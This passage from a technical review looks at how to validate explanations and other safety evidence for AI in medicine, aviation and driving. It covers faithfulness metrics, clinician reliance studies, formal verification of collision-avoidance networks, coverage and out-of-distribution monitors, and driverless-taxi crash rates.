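Selbæk and Hammer tested six measures on pairs of explanations whose correct ranking was known. Each pair had an intact explanation and a copy damaged by either adding noise to its curves or shuffling the curves' values. A useful measure should rank the intact version higher. The table shows how often each measure did so. Guessing would give 50%.

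| Measure | Mild noise | Shuffled values | Average over four kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 93.2% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

Faithfulness correlation tests whether deleting random groups of inputs lowers the score most for the groups with the highest total attribution. It did slightly better than Selbæk and Hammer's own measure, though the difference could be due to chance. Infidelity usually gave the shuffled explanation a better score, apparently because shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong values. Sparseness and complexity give better scores to explanations that concentrate on few inputs, and noise tends to exaggerate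 a few inputs at random. Neither is presented as a measure of faithfulness, but a reader who sees them listed beside faithfulness measures might assume that a better score means a better explanation.

Passing this test is not enough either because, like the weight-randomisation test for saliency maps, it is better at exposing failures than at confirming quality. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so an explanation that never changed would get a perfect score. This test may also favour some measures, because the researchers damaged the curves and several measures use attributions derived from them.

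Software has made these measures easy to run. Quantus, a popular toolkit, includes several dozen. One of them changes each input and scores, from −1 to 1, how well the output's response matches the attributions. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applied this measure to tables. A toolkit lets a tester compare several measures at once, but it also makes it easier to publish only the favorable results. A developer also can't rely on always using the explanation method with the best reputation. *AGOP-IxG*, a 2026 benchmark with controlled data, found that no attribution method was best under all conditions.

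Shanklin and colleagues think that much of the disagreement is legitimate. An explanation that picks out the drain could mean that the score depends on the drain, or that the drain alone would be enough to produce the score. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so neither is a faulty version of the other. A tester has to decide what the explanation claims, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure that the US bank Wells Fargo uses to explain credit refusals. It compares an applicant with an approved reference profile and chooses the reasons with the highest Shapley values. US rules require lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, which fixes part of what an explanation must claim, but the mathematics of Shapley values cannot justify the remaining choices.

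This argument explains why measures disagree, but it doesn't justify measures that give shuffled explanations better scores than the originals. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that anyone who publishes a measure should fill in a standard card listing its assumptions, its known failures and the ways a method could get an undeserved high score. Such a card wouldn't make a measure valid, but it would make the deletion score's dependence on the replacement pixels harder to overlook.

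### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a tester has a reliable way to recognise an unfaithful explanation, checks n independent explanations and finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Three hundred tests without a failure support a limit of 1%, as in the earlier example of 300 heat maps, and 30,000 support a limit of 0.01%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so supporting the 1% limit would then take roughly 475 tests.

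In its best result on the beer reviews, SHAP ranked a word with no influence first in 2.65% of cases. A method with that error rate would have a 0.03% chance of passing 300 tests without a mistake. A method that failed once in a thousand tests would have about a 74% chance. A team that wants a good method to pass reliably therefore needs to plan for more tests and allow a few failures.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If 30,000 video frames come from ten drives, frames from the same drive share roads and weather, so together they may provide little more evidence than ten tests. The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Camburu and colleagues counted only the mistakes they could prove, so the true error rates may have been higher.

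Rare cases need to be counted separately. If untreated collapsed lungs make up 1% of 30,000 X-rays, a perfect result on those 300 supports a limit of only 1% for those patients, a hundred times weaker than the overall figure. All these limits apply only to conditions like those in the sample, so even a large test on beer reviews doesn't show how a method will perform on X-rays from a new scanner.

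### A protocol for validation

A hospital that wants to use heat maps to find shortcuts in its collapsed-lung network could combine these methods as follows:

1. State the use. Engineers will look at the heat maps before the network goes into service, to decide whether it relies on anything other than signs of disease.
2. Define failure so that two people would count it the same way. For example, a map fails if it leaves out a feature that is enough to produce a positive score by itself. The test must therefore insert features alone as well as delete them.
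3. Set the highest acceptable failure rate before seeing any results. It should depend on how much harm a missed shortcut could do and on whether another check would catch it.
4. Choose controls. These should include networks with a planted shortcut, similar networks without it, networks with random weights, and shuffled heat maps. The hospital should also confirm that its measure of quality can tell good maps from damaged ones.
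5. Test rare and difficult cases separately, with enough of each to support the chosen limit. Untreated patients and unfamiliar scanners would need their own samples.
6. Test with the engineers who will use the maps. A faithful map is no use to them if they overlook the drain or see shortcuts that aren't there.
7. Repeat the relevant tests after each change to the model, because a retrained network may use different evidence and the method may explain it less well.

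Existing studies cover some of these steps well. Camburu and colleagues defined failures that anyone could count, Pando included sound controls, and Fel and colleagues examined what happens after retraining. But none of these studies, nor the one by Selbæk and Hammer, set a maximum failure rate for a particular safety-critical use or tested whether the intended users benefited. Gipiškis and Kurasova compared eleven surveys of the field from 2021 to 2025 and found that automated measures dominate and tests with users and experts are underrepresented.

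## Do explanations help people make safer decisions?

A medical network usually gives its output to a doctor, who can accept or reject it. The doctor's decision determines the patient's care, so the accuracy that matters is that of the doctor and the network together. Even a heat map that passes every test of faithfulness may not help the patient if the doctor ignores or misreads it.

Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept every output will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, so experimenters need to count the two separately. Ideally they also record what each person thought before seeing the output, because a doctor who would have made the network's mistake on her own has not over-relied on it.

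### What review does to the error rate

Suppose a model errs in a share e of cases. Reviewers correct a share c of its errors, which is their catch rate, and wrongly overturn a share w of its correct outputs. Then

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Over-reliance lowers c, and under-reliance raises w. The following numbers are invented. A black box errs in 4% of cases and reviewers catch 10% of its errors. An interpretable model errs in 5%, but reviewers can follow its reasoning and catch 40%. In both cases they overturn 1% of correct outputs. For 10,000 patients, that gives:

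| | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 400 | 500 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 40 | 200 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers overturn | 96 | 95 |
| Final errors | 456 | 395 |

The less accurate model has the lower final error, 3.95% against 4.56%. With the other numbers fixed, this holds only if reviewers catch more than about 28% of its errors.

In this example, the black box makes 400 errors without review, fewer than with it, so its reviewers do more harm than good. If the hospital dropped that review, the interpretable model would need a catch rate above 39% to do better than the black box, and at 40% it would be ahead by five patients in 10,000. If readable reasons led reviewers to overturn 2% of correct outputs, the interpretable model's final error rate would be 4.9%, worse than the black box with or without review.

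### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Interpretable models are meant to let people see the reasoning and notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model's predictions. Some also saw the model's weights, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but for nearly every apartment, both versions predicted the same price, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from the presentation.

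People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were much better at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box did, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to make the model err. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see how much it added per bathroom corrected the prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

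The extra numbers in the transparent model probably distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. When participants made their own estimates before seeing any model, those with the transparent version corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth experiment, a short note saying that the apartment was unusual almost removed the disadvantage of transparency. The participants were lay people pricing apartments, and a radiologist might cope better with the detail. But the model was about as easy to understand as models get, and reading it did not help participants catch the error.

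### Biased models in a hospital

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 JAMA study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

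Each clinician then saw three patients with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. The table shows the change in the clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
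|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, but the 95% confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have recovered nothing. Some maps did show the problem, because they highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia. A clinician who understood that had good reason to distrust the prediction, but as Jabbour put it, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes doctors will spot shortcuts at the bedside, though an engineer with hundreds of maps and time to compare them has a better chance.

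### The same explanation for lay people and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about exactly ten. Everyone saw its prediction and its confidence, and three of the four groups also got an explanation. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

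| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every gain in the table when the AI was right comes with a larger loss when it was wrong. The text seems to have made people more likely to follow the AI rather than better at judging when it was right. It was still the best option on average, because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, text would beat a prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at the overall column would choose the text without seeing that it led to worse decisions about the people the AI misdiagnosed.

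The researchers also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong AI predictions barely lowered their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient. That is partly true, since medical students deferred more on the same task. But without AI the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so they had few correct answers to lose. With AI this rose to about 33%, although the AI's suggestion was right in about 79% of cases. Their top three answers with AI included the right disease in about 60% of cases, so they had apparently often listed the AI's suggestion below their own, which looks more like under-reliance than good judgement.

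After the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reported that clinicians performed best when the AI gave a prediction without an explanation. Their gain was 8.1 points smaller with a text explanation than with the prediction alone, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Physicians' confidence did track their accuracy better with text explanations than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08), which can help them recognize when to ask a specialist.

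### Brain scans and under-reliance

Clinicians may do more harm by rejecting good AI advice than by following bad advice. In a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with only the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*). Under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding.

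Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis when readers had correct, annotated AI advice rather than no advice. A reader who was right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with such advice. However, this figure includes the benefit of the prediction as well as that of the annotations, and it leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong.

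The balance between the two kinds of mistake also depends on how often the AI is right. It was right on about 40 of the 50 scans, or 80%. A reader who rejects a tenth of the correct advice gets four scans wrong. To get four wrong through over-reliance, she would have to accept four of the ten or so wrong outputs. As networks improve, under-reliance will therefore tend to account for a larger share of the mistakes, even if the remaining wrong outputs are the ones that cause deaths.

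Radiologists seem prone to this mistake in other settings too. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors, who found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. The radiologists also overlooked the correlation between their own impression and the AI's, which makes agreement between the two weaker confirmation than it seems. Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that unless these habits can be corrected, it is best to give each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. *Calibrating Reliance* reports similar behaviour among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. AI advice raised their accuracy by only two points, and failure to use it was a bigger problem than misuse.

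### Persuasion, confidence and the kind of explanation

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) compared local explanations, which concern the X-ray being read, with global ones, which show similar images from earlier cases. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated assistant. They trusted advice with local explanations more readily, whether or not it was correct. The type of explanation also affected their diagnoses without their knowing it, so asking doctors which explanation they find useful is a poor way to choose one.

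Written explanations are especially persuasive. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners relied too much on AI advice about chest X-rays when it came with a written explanation, and less so when the text was paired with a saliency map. Persuasive explanations can also improve decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups. Those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw its answer without an explanation. These figures are rough because each group had only 23 to 30 physicians.

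Explanations sometimes affect people's trust and confidence more than their decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians trusted the system more and were more confident in their diagnoses when it provided explanations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), did find a significant gain in accuracy over predictions alone. The gain was unrelated to the dermatologists' experience, which doesn't fit well with the idea that expertise determines who benefits. Heat maps gave little help to neurosurgeons reading brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with predictions,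 and 88.5% accurate with SmoothGrad heat maps added, though this last increase was not statistically significant.

### The average effect is small

The results are mixed, so either side can easily find a study to support it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 medical studies of how explanations affect performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

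*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks from medicine and elsewhere. People given AI predictions and explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, a moderate effect. They performed 0.09 standard deviations better than people given predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, explanations would add about one point.

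Even that may overstate the benefit of explanations. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, using signs such as poor randomisation or selective reporting. The advantage of explanations over predictions alone was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or set of examples) made no clear difference.

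The meta-analysis measures the share of all decisions that people got right, so it mixes cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. This limits what it can show about safety, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. The skin study shows how much such an average can obscure the difference between the two kinds of case.

### Do reviewers catch enough errors?

In the invented example, the interpretable model needed a catch rate above 28%, compared with 10% for the black box. Few experiments report catch rates, but Xu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate if the photographs the AI got wrong were as hard as the others. Lay people would then have caught about 55% of its errors with a bare prediction and 49% with text. Both rates exceed 28%, but guessing between two answers would catch half the errors, and by the same estimate lay people overturned 17% to 22%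 of the AI's correct outputs. Overall, they were right 75.8% of the time, while the AI alone was right 83.3% of the time. The physicians probably caught little more than a tenth of the errors, because they found it so hard to name the right disease without help.

In this example, the argument for interpretability holds only if seeing the reasons raises people's catch rate by 18 points. No result here shows a gain near that size. Text explanations lowered lay people's accuracy on the AI's errors by 6.5 points compared with a bare prediction. Jabbour's heat maps raised accuracy with the biased models by about two points, and the upper end of the confidence interval is 7.2. Her figure covers three diagnoses per patient and is not strictly a catch rate, but it doesn't suggest an 18-point gain.

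These two experiments used post-hoc explanations, which may be unfaithful as well as unhelpful, so they do not show how doctors would use an interpretable model. The apartment experiments used an interpretable model, and showing people how it worked made them worse at correcting its largest error. In medicine, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* tested a prototype-based network with ten sonographers who estimated the age of a pregnancy from images. Seeing the network's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but ten people are too few to show how often doctors in general would catch its mistakes.

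People might catch more of a network's errors with practice. But a doctor who never finds out which outputs were wrong is unlikely to learn when to overrule the network. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. None of them compared people who got this feedback with people who did not. Most of the published evidence may therefore describe people who were new to checking an AI, even when they were experts in the subject.

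### When there are only seconds to decide

The experiments above involved people at desks, so the evidence for cars and cockpits is mostly indirect. A radiologist can usually study an annotation for as long as she likes, and in the brain-scan trial the annotations did not make reading significantly faster. Drivers and pilots may have only seconds to use an explanation. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second, and an airliner approaching at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope reaches the ground about 16 seconds after it passes 200 feet.

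Under time pressure, noticing an error helps only if the person acts soon enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without an explanation a driver notices 40% of a system's errors and reacts in time to 90% of those, or 36% of all errors. A detailed display might help her notice 60%, but if reading it slows her so much that she reacts in time to only half of those, the total falls to 30%.

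Beaudouin and colleagues warn that an explanation detailed enough for an audit could overwhelm someone making a decision. The apartment experiments give this some support, since a short note about an unusual case helped people correct errors more than seeing all the model's weights did.

Time pressure also rules out one of the more promising remedies for over-reliance, having people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. A driver, for example, has no time to form a separate opinion about every braking decision. When Xu and colleagues showed physicians the AI's answer and written explanation first, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher than when the physicians answered first. This measure is crude because each physician saw only two or three wrong outputs. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

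Longer explanations can still be useful before and after a decision. Drivers could study typical failures in training, much as the people who saw CW-Net's concepts learned to predict what the robotaxi would do. A crew could agree before an approach to abandon the landing if the network's estimate of the runway's position differs from the other instruments' estimate by more than a set distance. At 200 feet, they would then only have to compare two numbers instead of interpreting a heat map.

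## What evidence is needed besides explanations?

A crew that checks a network's position estimate against another at 200 feet has a reason to accept or reject the network's estimate, even without knowing how the network produced it. Engineers can collect other evidence of this kind, including mathematical proofs, records of the conditions they have tested, monitors that run during use, and crash statistics.

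### A property of a collision-avoidance network

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Researchers often test verification tools on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version of ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks that could replace the table and together take up less than 3 megabytes.

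Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The aircraft follows the option with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so a fault could lie between the tested encounters.

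One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In feet, radians and feet per second, the property covers every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_other ≥ 960

and requires that

score(clear of conflict) > lowest of the other four scores

The program, called a solver, searches for a counterexample, which is an input in this set that breaks the requirement. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the requirement holds for every input in the set, including those that nobody simulated.

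### How a solver splits the cases

ReLUs make the search difficult because each one follows a different rule for positive and negative inputs. The two-input X-ray network, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose that each sign can be partly visible, so that x1 and x2 can take any value from 0 to 1. The property to prove is that the score is at least 0.7 whenever x1 is at least 0.8. A counterexample would need a score below 0.7, and the solver looks for one in two cases:

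- If 1 − x1 − x2 is positive or zero, the ReLU leaves it unchanged and f = x1 + x2. This sum cannot be below 0.7, because x1 alone is at least 0.8.
- If 1 − x1 − x2 is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and f = 1, which is not below 0.7 either.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds. Each case involves only linear inequalities, which the solver can handle with a standard technique called the simplex method. But each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 ReLUs could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every network.

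Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It calculates the highest and lowest values that can reach each ReLU, which often rule out one of the two cases. In the example, if x2 were at least 0.3, then 1 − x1 − x2 could never exceed −0.1, and the solver could ignore the positive case. Reluplex also lets a trial solution break a ReLU's rule temporarily, then tries to repair it, and splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for these limits to settle the rest.

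Newer tools go further by enclosing a ReLU between straight lines, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe. If the value h that reaches a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

In the example, h lies between −1 and 0.2, so the ReLU's output is at most (h + 1)/6, which never exceeds 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.8, which proves the property without any splitting. However, these lines overestimate the range of outputs the network can produce, so a tool that uses only them may fail to prove a true property. The best tools use the lines first and split only when the lines aren't enough.

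### Results from 2017 to 2026

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove the head-on property for all 42 networks they tested it on, in just under eight hours. Their 171 checks across ten properties produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 time-outs. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing in total.

Of the counterexamples, 35 broke a property about distant, slow aircraft, and the researchers judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The remaining counterexample was a real fault. One network's advice for that input differed from the lookup table's, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

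Verification has since become much faster. In an annual contest for verification tools, three of the thirteen entrants solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Proofs are still difficult for image networks. The contest's object detector is a simplified version of a well-known one, and its images are only 52 pixels wide. One of the harder sets of problems uses image classifiers that their developers trained to make proofs possible. The property to prove is that a small picture keeps its correct label even if an attacker changes every pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range. One network classified 83.5% of the pictures correctly, and a leading tool could prove the property for 66.0%. A wider network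 was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the tool could prove the property for only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. When the allowed change was 8/255, accuracy fell to about 57% and the provable share to about 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these pictures correctly, so a team that requires proofs may give up far more accuracy than one that requires named concepts.

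### What a proof leaves open

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, so Katz and colleagues do not guarantee that its answers are correct. At the 2026 contest, the fourth-place tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to supply a proof that another program can check.

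The property may also be weaker than it sounds. In the head-on case, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they will meet in less than a second. The proof guarantees that the network will not call this situation clear, but by then a turn of 3 degrees per second could hardly help. Proving that the aircraft will miss each other would require a model of how they move and proofs about the advice given much earlier.

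For images, the larger difficulty is specifying the property to be verified. Engineers can express "straight ahead" as an inequality about an angle, but nobody can write inequalities over pixels that describe every pedestrian. Instead, engineers usually check that small changes to one picture with a known label don't change the network's classification. This gives no guarantee about pictures outside that range of changes.

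Proofs work best when the inputs are measured quantities and the danger is easy to state. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, studied networks that use 84 such quantities to suggest how a car should move on a motorway. If another vehicle is on the left, the network should not suggest moving left at speed. The researchers trained several networks on the same data and calculated the highest leftward speed that each could suggest in that situation:

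| Neurons | Highest leftward speed (metres per second) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.69 | 5 seconds |
| 80 | 0.47 | 9 minutes |
| 100 | 2.11 | 28 seconds |
| 160 | 1.96 | 11 minutes |
| 200 | 1.73 | 3.7 hours |
| 240 | Not found, but proved to be no more than 3 | 3.1 hours for the proof |

Networks trained on the same data thus had very different worst cases, and only some met the safety requirement. An average score on held-out data could easily hide such a difference. The table also shows how quickly the required computation can grow, and even the largest of these networks is tiny by current standards.

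### Which conditions have the engineers tested?

Engineers have to test for properties they can't prove, and they need to know whether the tests cover the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to measure this coverage for VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They divided each of its five inputs into ranges, such as one-second steps for the time until the aircraft are closest. This gave 55,296,000 combinations of ranges, and at least one test should reach each combination.

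They reduced the number to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. They then removed cells from which no collision could follow. With t seconds left, a maximum climb or descent of 3,200 feet per minute and a danger zone of 100 feet, the altitude difference matters only if it is at most

100 + (3,200/60) × t feet

With ten seconds left, that is 633 feet. After the researchers also removed cases in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, 76,416 cells remained. About 1.97 million rows of simulation data from earlier work reached only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.6%. The simulations had not been designed for coverage, but the result shows that a huge number of test cases can miss nearly all the relevant conditions.

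Stefani and colleagues say that their method discards no safety-relevant combination, but this depends on the assumptions behind the first reduction, one of which looks risky. Katz and colleagues found that the ACAS Xu networks strongly favour their previous advice. If VerticalCAS behaves similarly, a test with one previous piece of advice is weak evidence about the other eight. Stefani and colleagues also point out that a single test counts a cell as covered, even if the system behaved incorrectly in it, so they describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

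### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A system in service also has to detect when it is operating outside the conditions in which it was tested. The simplest check sets separate limits for each quantity, such as an aircraft's speed or the visibility. However, each quantity can be within its limits while the combination is untested.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a check based on recorded conditions. Around each recorded point i they place a function αᵢ, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For new conditions x, they combine the functions:

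α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If only two recorded points are nearby and their functions give 0.6 and 0.5, α(x) is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. Conditions count as familiar if α(x) reaches a cut-off, which engineers set by deciding how often the check may wrongly reject acceptable conditions. If the check accepts an example known to be outside the domain, a program shrinks the functions responsible until the check rejects it. An advantage of this method is that it always gives the same result for the same data, which a neural detector might not do after retraining. But it only checks measured conditions such as altitude and speed, so it can miss something unusual in a camera image taken at an ordinary altitude.

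Other monitors examine the network's output. Engineers can train several networks for the same task and reject the result when their outputs differ, but networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake. A monitor can also examine the values inside the network, as researchers at Stanford did in a study of a landing system.

### The Stanford landing system

Valentin and colleagues studied a network that finds the four corners of a runway in an image, from which a separate calculation works out the aircraft's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. The images came from two simulators and two satellite sources, which show the same kind of scene in different visual styles.

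The researchers wanted to know whether the network relied on the runway or on incidental details such as colours and haze. The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers trained a dictionary of 512 features on these descriptions, similar to the sparse dictionaries described earlier, and allowed at most eight features per patch. The dictionary reproduced more than 90% of the variation in a held-out sample.

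To sort the features, the researchers measured how often each one was active in images from each of the four sources. To take two invented examples, a feature active on 2.0%, 2.1%, 1.9% and 2.0% of patches probably represents something all the sources share, such as runway edges. One active on 6%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 1% more likely represents the style of one source. The researchers divided the standard deviation of each feature's four rates by their average, which gives about 0.04 and 1.2 in these examples. They labelled the half with the lowest values "content" and the other half "style".

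They then estimated how much the network's output relied on each feature by multiplying the feature's average strength by its weight in the last layer. Content features accounted for 81.7% of the total. This figure is less reassuring when compared with the same measurement on a weaker network with the same design. The better network started from one that other researchers had trained on a large image collection, while the weaker one learned only from runway images. The table gives averages over five training runs.

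| | Better network | Weaker network |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.91 pixels | 3.19 pixels |
| Mean error | 4.39 pixels | 7.45 pixels |
| Reliance on content | 81.7% | 79.8% |

The reliance figures varied by about five points between runs, so the difference between the two networks' figures could easily be due to chance. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that reliance on content cannot explain why one network was more accurate. A certifier who looked only at this measure would have no reason to prefer the more accurate network, even though the other's median error is well above two pixels.

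The measure might still expose a network that relied mostly on style, but the study did not test one. A fairer trial would include networks deliberately trained to use a shortcut. The labels are also uncertain, because if all four sources show mostly clear skies, a feature that responds to clear skies would count as content.

The researchers also used the features to build a monitor. It calculates the probability that the image contains what the network needs:

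p = σ(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ)

Here aⱼ is 1 if feature j is active and 0 otherwise, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Training could not make b positive or any βⱼ negative, so the monitor treats the runway as missing by default, and an active feature can only raise the probability that it is present. A penalty on large weights left an average of 34 features in use, 78% of them content features. With these, the monitor achieved an AUC of 0.96.

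That is a good result on a fairly easy test. The unsuitable images were artificial crops that left out all four corners of the runway. The landing system relies on another program to find the runway and crop the image around it, so the monitor could probably detect when that program had failed completely. The test did not include fog, worn markings or a visible runway whose corners the network had misplaced. The AUC therefore shows that the monitor can usually detect a missing runway, but not whether it can detect a dangerous position estimate.

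### Crash rates from the road

Field evidence comes from actual use, so it doesn't depend on test conditions being realistic. Driverless taxis have provided the most so far. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025.

To judge such a record, researchers have to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on the same roads. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, made this estimate in a 2025 paper for the first 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took human crash rates from police records for those areas, left out motorways because the taxis did not use them, and adjusted for the parts of each city where the taxis drove most. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a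 suspected serious injury than expected at the human rate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%.

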